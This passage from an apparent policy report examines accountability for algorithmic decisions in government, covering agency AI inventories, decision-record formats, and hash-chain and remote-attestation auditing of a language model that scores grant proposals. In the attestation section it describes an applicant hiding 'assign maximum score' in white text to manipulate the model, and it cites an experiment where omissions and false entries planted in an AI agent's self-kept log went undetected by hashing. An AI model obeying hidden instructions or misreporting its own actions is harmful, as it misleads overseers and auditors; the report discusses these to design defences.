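| NASA | Said its one system had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and an independent review as incomplete |
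| State | Retired one system; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; another in use had not met all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact systems in use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not reply to FedScoop |

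The rule had some effect, since agencies withdrew several systems around the deadline. Veterans Affairs also had far more to do than NASA or Labor, and its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But all of this information comes from the agencies themselves. A completed entry for testing shows only that the agency filled in that field, and an outsider would need the test results to know whether the system works. There is reason to be cautious, because reviewers in an earlier study of public records, cited by Gaikwad and colleagues, could verify fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

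Reclassification is the easiest way to comply, because a system that is no longer labelled high-impact no longer needs the safeguards. It may be justified, as the Energy Department's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant unlikely to be the principal basis for many decisions about people's rights. But the agency chooses the new label and also benefits from it. If agencies published a reason for each change, outsiders could tell whether they were correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards.

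Agencies rarely used waivers. The one FedScoop describes, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a system that wasn't even classed as high-impact. The scarcity of waivers could mean that the requirements are manageable. But since five large departments published nothing, it could also mean that agencies that miss the requirements see little need to ask permission.

Homeland Security is the most worrying of the five. Its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their biometric data, so a wrong match could have serious consequences within minutes. The department had known the deadline for a year. It had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which might explain a late inventory but not using the app without publishing evidence of the safeguards.

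### Where the two sets of rules differ

| Question | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new check? | A scheduled review, or a change in the system's functions or scope | Signs of poor performance or harm in continuing monitoring |
| What can outsiders see? | The full impact assessment, plus a review or summary from Level II | An inventory with the status of each safeguard, and any waivers |
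| What can an affected person use? | Notice and reasons for refusals from Level II, and information on how to challenge a decision | An appeal process, but no required notice |

Canada's triggers are easier to apply to a planned change, because a department knows when it has extended a system to new clients. They work less well when the client population changes without a decision by the department, as it did when the pandemic brought a surge of new claims. The American approach should catch that kind of change if somebody is monitoring the right thing. A department needs both approaches. The Canadian directive requires monitoring, but it doesn't specify a monitoring result that would require a new assessment.

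Canada also publishes better evidence about individual systems. Outsiders can recalculate the Employment Insurance score, compare two versions and find the contradictions, all without asking the department. The EU's planned rights assessment will give the public only a summary. The American inventories are better for comparing agencies because they show which safeguards each system lacks. Canada could add this information to its register with a few more columns.

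For the person affected, Canada's rules are stronger from Level II upwards, and at Level I the two countries have the same gap. Suppose the Employment Insurance model wrongly closes a recalculation that would have raised someone's benefit. No one has refused them anything, so they get no reasons, and they will ask an officer to look again only if they suspect a mistake. An American agency with a similar high-impact model would have to offer an appeal, but the claimant would have just as little reason to use it. In both countries, the office would fix most of this problem by sending a short letter to tell the claimant that it had closed the recalculation without an officer's review and how to request one.

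## Two proposals for decision records that can be checked

A letter telling claimants that a model closed their case helps only if the office can answer their questions, which depends on what it recorded at the time. Most of the rules described so far require offices to keep logs or publish assessments, but few set out what the record of a single decision should contain. Two proposals from 2026 address this. One lists the questions people must be able to answer from a decision record, and the other uses cryptography to show which model produced an output and whether anyone has changed it since. Neither has been tried in a real benefits office.

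### What to record at each stage

The first proposal builds on reviewability, an idea that *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) took from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether it was the best decision. Explaining the model answers only part of that question, because a model can work as its designers intended while the office uses it for the wrong purpose or feeds it another person's data.

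Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The last column gives examples for a benefits office:

| Stage | Steps | What the office might record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted a model, the legal advice it received, the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the past cases came from, how it handled missing data, test results by group |
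| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Inputs, score and model version, what the official did, what happened to the payment |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found, what the office released and to whom |

The stages matter because evidence of a fault may come from a different stage than the decision it affects. For example, government lawyers gave their early warning about Robodebt at the commissioning stage, so even a perfect log of every debt would not have contained it.

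At the decision-making stage, the office should record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. But it should not record everything. An investigator may learn less from ten million log lines than from a hundred well-chosen pages, so the records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. This is good advice, but Cobbe and colleagues left formats to future guidance, so an office still has to work out what a record should look like.

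### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a format for the record of a single decision. Somebody who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to use it in four ways:

- explain why the office reached the decision
- bound it, meaning work out what the decision may and may not be relied on for
- re-derive it by repeating the steps, or see exactly why that isn't possible
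- challenge it

Brandes arrives at ten questions by removal. If a record leaves any one of them unanswered, at least one of the four uses fails.

Suppose an office refuses someone housing support because savings above €10,000 disqualify applicants. The applicant shares an account containing €11,000 with a brother. The table shows a possible record of this decision. The letters E, B, R and C mark the uses that depend on each answer.

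| Question | Uses | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | E, R, C | The applicant claimed to qualify for housing support from 1 March. |
| 2. Why was it not already settled? | E, B | The form gave savings of €5,500, but the bank reported €11,000. |
| 3. On what material was it decided? | E, R, C | The form, the bank's report of 28 February, and a score of 41 from version 3.2 of the model. |
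| 4. Who or what decided? | E, C | A housing support officer, who saw the score but was free to depart from it. |
| 5. Under which rule, applied how? | E, R, C | The €10,000 savings limit. The officer counted the whole balance of a joint account. |
| 6. What resulted, and where and for how long? | E, B, R, C | Refusal of this application only. The applicant may apply again at any time. |
| 7. What does the decision not establish? | B | That the applicant hid savings or committed fraud. |
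| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | B, C | The applicant's savings stay above the limit, and the limit does not change. |
| 9. Can it be re-derived? | R | Yes for the savings rule and the score. A program can't repeat the officer's judgement about the joint account. |
| 10. On what grounds and where can it be challenged? | C | The balance is wrong or part of it belongs to someone else. Write to the review team by 20 April. |

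The applicant can see from the fifth answer that the officer counted the brother's money, and can reply with evidence of who paid it in. A standard reason such as "savings too high" would have hidden the mistake. The seventh answer is useful if another department later sees the word "refused" and suspects fraud.

The questions fit benefits fairly well, but they leave out some things that a claimant or auditor would want. The tenth question covers the grounds for a challenge and how to make one, but not the deadline, so the sample answer adds a deadline.

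The format also has no place for what happens after the decision, because the office is supposed to write the record when it decides. Brandes's checks flag a record made more than 24 hours after the decision, since a reader can't tell a late explanation from a rationalisation. The result of an appeal would therefore need a linked record, and auditors need those results, as Allegheny's logs showed.

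A bigger problem is that Brandes reserves these records for "unsettled" claims, which can't be decided by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. Centrelink could have said that its averaging formula settled every debt raised under Robodebt. Brandes treats a fixed rule as unsettled when people can reasonably dispute the choice of rule, but the office that chose the rule is the least likely to consider it disputable. For benefits, it would be safer to keep these records for every decision that goes against a claimant.

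### A complete record can still be false

Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse:

- Conformance: the record has all its parts, and they agree with each other. A program can check this.
- Adequacy: the answers are specific enough to use. This takes a reader, since "contact the relevant team" fills the tenth field without helping anyone.
- Fidelity: the record is true. Checking this takes evidence from outside the record.
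- Merits: the decision was right.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true. The decision may still be wrong. If the housing officer truthfully records counting the whole joint account, the record is sufficient, and a reviewer can use it to find the error.

Suppose instead that the officer accepted the model's score without opening the bank's report and filled in the same ten answers. The record would look just as good, but it would be false. An auditor could find out only from something the officer didn't write, such as the case-management system's log of which documents staff opened. This is a serious problem for systems that rely on human review, because the official who skipped the review also writes the record of it.

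Brandes tested how much an automatic check can detect. Brandes took three invented records, about a dataset label, an image licence and a clinical trial, and made 164 copies with one defect each, then ran a standard format check on the copies.

| Defect | Copies | Caught by the format check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing section | 51 | 51 |
| A blank answer | 60 | 0 |
| A missing field specific to that type of decision | 23 | 0 |
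| Parts that contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

The check missed 113 of the 164 defects, but that share depends entirely on how many copies of each kind Brandes chose to make, so it doesn't estimate how often such checks fail on real records. Three further checks caught those 113, which is unsurprising because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

Two other results are more informative. Brandes removed everything from a record that the format allowed, and the record still passed the format check with no claim, rule, reason or route of challenge. The format's five example records passed all four checks, although they used identical text about how to challenge five very different kinds of decision. A benefits office that writes its refusals from templates would probably repeat text in the same way. The office could at least search for reasons that appear word for word in hundreds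 of records.

### The questions applied to a real database

Brandes also tried the questions on a format that other people had designed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove or restrict content submit a statement of reasons to a public database, which listed about 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. The database's format answers four questions in full: the material considered, who decided, the rule, and the result with its scope. It answers two in part, namely what was asserted and what the decision does not establish. The other four have no field at all:

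- why the matter was unsettled
- what the decision depends on
- whether anyone can re-derive it
- how to challenge it

The law requires platforms to tell affected users how to challenge a decision in the statement they send them, so the omission of this information from the public copy is less serious than it sounds. A benefits office could reasonably do the same, giving the claimant a full record and publishing a shorter one.

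Platforms don't always fill in the fields properly. Brandes drew 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, which a program that looks for blank fields would have accepted.

The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. A stricter reading raises the figure from 18 to 24. Brandes also wrote the questions with a particular format in mind and raised three of the database's grades after marking it. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the finding that compulsory fields lead to filler is easy to believe.

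### A log with one altered entry

The second proposal, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), concerns fidelity. A public funding agency uses a language model to score research proposals, and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency keeps the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants can't write for the model. An auditor still needs to know that the agency used the model it had approved and didn't change the scores afterwards.

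The design relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash also covers the hash before it, which makes the log hard to alter unnoticed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small working version, in which an auditor checks the log by recalculating every hash in order.

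A toy version is simple enough to calculate by hand. Take a log of three proposals with scores out of 100, and let the code for each entry be:

code = remainder when (7 × previous code + score) is divided by 97

The first entry uses 1 as its previous code. Someone later changes proposal B's score from 41 to 74.

| Proposal | Original score | Stored code | Score after the change | Recalculated code |
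|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 69 | 62 | 69 |
| B | 41 | 39 | 74 | 72 |
| C | 77 | 59 | 77 | 96 |

An auditor who recalculates the codes gets 72 for proposal B, where the log has 39. If the culprit also replaces the 39 with 72, the mismatch moves to proposal C, whose code should now be 96. The culprit therefore has to rewrite every code from B onwards. The log is then consistent again, and the auditor can detect the change only if somebody outside the agency kept a copy of the original final code, 59.

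The toy code is far too weak for real use, because changing B to 74 and C to 40 also produces a final code of 59. A real hash function such as SHA-256 covers the whole entry and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. An outside copy is still needed, though, because whoever controls the storage could recalculate the entire chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a similar logging tool, acknowledges this problem and leaves outside copies to future work. A benefits office could keep an outside copy cheaply by emailing the latest hash to the national auditor every evening.

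### How remote attestation works

A hash chain protects a score once it is in the log, but it doesn't show which model produced the score. For that, Bicakci uses remote attestation, in which a computer chip vouches for the software running on it:

1. The agency publishes hashes of the model, scoring guide, instructions and software it has approved. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents.
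2. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then converts the file to plain text and hashes that too. The conversion removes hidden text, because an applicant might have written "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. The agency logs anything suspicious it finds.
3. The agency loads the approved model and scoring guide into a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't look into or change.
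4. The processor hashes everything loaded into the sealed area. It signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, along with a fresh number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. If the agency had loaded a different scoring guide, they would not match.
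6. The model scores the proposal. Before the result leaves the sealed area, the software there signs a bundle that contains the score, its hash, the hashes of the proposal, the processor's report and the time.

If an applicant later complains, an auditor can check that the bundle refers to the file the applicant submitted, that the approved model and guide were loaded, that the score hasn't changed since, and that the bundle predates the complaint.

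The conversion to plain text happens outside the sealed area, so the auditor should repeat it to check that the agency didn't drop an inconvenient paragraph. The agency also publishes the list of approved hashes, which gives it a conflict of interest. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

### What the signed bundle doesn't prove

The bundle is good evidence of which model, scoring guide and input produced an output, but it doesn't show that the score was fair. Bicakci says that a biased model or a bad scoring guide would pass every check. If Amsterdam had kept such bundles for its welfare model, the city could have proved with little doubt that the approved model had produced the biased flags.

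The bundle also does not prove that the agency kept every result. As Yorke's repeated runs showed, a language model can give different answers to the same input. An employee could score a favoured proposal three times and log only the best result, and the bundle for that result would still be genuine. An outside record of every run would expose this, but the hash chain alone would not.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) formally proves that if an organisation writes all the records itself, signing them cannot establish that the log is complete, because the organisation could leave out an action without changing anything the auditor sees. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed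 all 28.

Suppose a benefits office claims that an official reviews every refusal. The post room, which the review team doesn't control, keeps a list of refusal letters. One letter with no matching entry in a complete review log is enough to disprove the claim. To support it, an auditor would have to match every letter to a review. If the office had lost the review log for the week being checked, nobody could tell whether the claim was true for that week, and Zhao recommends that auditors report this and name the missing record.

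Bicakci's bundle also ends with the model's output. The panel records its own decision separately, and no chip verifies what its members read. The design could therefore confirm the score and the model version, which are part of the third answer in the housing record, but not that the officer looked at the bank's report. A post-room list or a log of opened documents is less sophisticated but would be more useful to most benefits offices.

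Secrecy is also harder to defend for benefits than for grants. Applicants for research money might exploit a published scoring guide, but claimants are entitled to know the rules they have to meet. Fraud models are an exception, but the DWP could easily adopt one part of the design for them. It withheld even the version of its Advances model, but it could publish a hash of the model with each fairness assessment, so that outsiders could tell when the model had changed.

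### Money, privacy and trust in the chip

Bicakci has not measured the cost of the design. The best available figures come from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, who ran safety tests on a small language model inside one of Amazon's sealed environments. Processing 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. A 20,000-token proposal would cost $1.16 instead of about two cents, which a funding agency could easily afford. Speed would be more of a problem, since each proposal would take about three hours at the prototype's pace. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in sealed areas to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

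Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed environments, and Bicakci accepts that a hostile state might be able to forge a report. The risk is modest for research grants and probably even smaller for housing support, where careless configuration is a much more likely problem than state forgery.

Storage is a minor cost if an office keeps only the records it needs. At 5 kilobytes each, records for all 1.4 million advances that the DWP paid in 2024-25 would take up 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Staff time costs more. If an official takes ten minutes to complete a ten-question record and the office refuses 10,000 applications a year, the records take nearly 1,700 hours, or about one full-time job. A program could fill in several of the answers, but the answers about judgement are the slowest to write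 and the most useful to a claimant.

Privacy is a more serious concern. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records of decisions about vulnerable people could do harm if they leaked, and could attract the police or surveillance agencies. A hash chain also makes deletion difficult, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store personal documents elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log, so the office can delete a document without breaking the chain. Each hash must include random data, because otherwise anyone could recover a date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matched.

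### How staff respond to record-keeping

Records also change the behaviour of the people who keep them. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in sectors such as commerce and finance. Record-keeping had changed their organisation, according to 58 respondents, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful, but 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records.

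One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes" to information so that it met their targets, then reversing them after the audit. Brandes cites the survey as evidence that some staff falsify records. That fairly describes this account, but Chappidi and colleagues mention outright falsification only as something staff may do. The survey shows that such evasion exists, but not how common it is, because they did not count how often it happens and the respondents volunteered through an online platform.

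A hash chain with an outside copy would have exposed those mass changes, because the log would have kept both the edit and its reversal. It would not stop an official from entering a false reason. That temptation grows when managers use the records to judge staff, as 47 of the respondents said their organisations did. One described an "Orwellian feeling". An official who expects a reprimand for every departure from the model's advice has a reason to agree with it, or to write that they checked a file they never opened. To get honest override records, an office should probably keep them out of performance reviews.

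### Would better records help anyone appeal?

Nobody has shown that either proposal improves real appeals. Brandes did no tests with readers, and Bicakci's paper describes a design but reports no trial. Zhao and Ojewale and colleagues also leave practical tests to future work.

The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases (93%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for those who obtained none. A good explanation made little difference by itself. Challengers lost all four cases in which the organisation explained its decision in detail but gave no access to evidence.

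This is encouraging for anyone who wants better records, but as Stewart acknowledges, it is weak evidence of causation. Lawyers choose strong cases, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people would be more likely to win anyway. The sample may also omit ordinary benefit appeals.

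Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Someone refused by a model could submit up to 50 altered versions of their details to a test copy of the same model version and see whether the result changed. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would do the testing. The tester would choose which details to vary. If the office reran the model instead, it could pick the one change that suited it.

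Testing the ten questions would be much easier. An office could invent refusals with known mistakes, give welfare advisers either the usual letter or a ten-question record, and count how many find the mistake. With about 95 advisers in each group, the test would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who find it. Advisers are better at this than most claimants, so the office should then repeat the test with people who have claimed the benefit.
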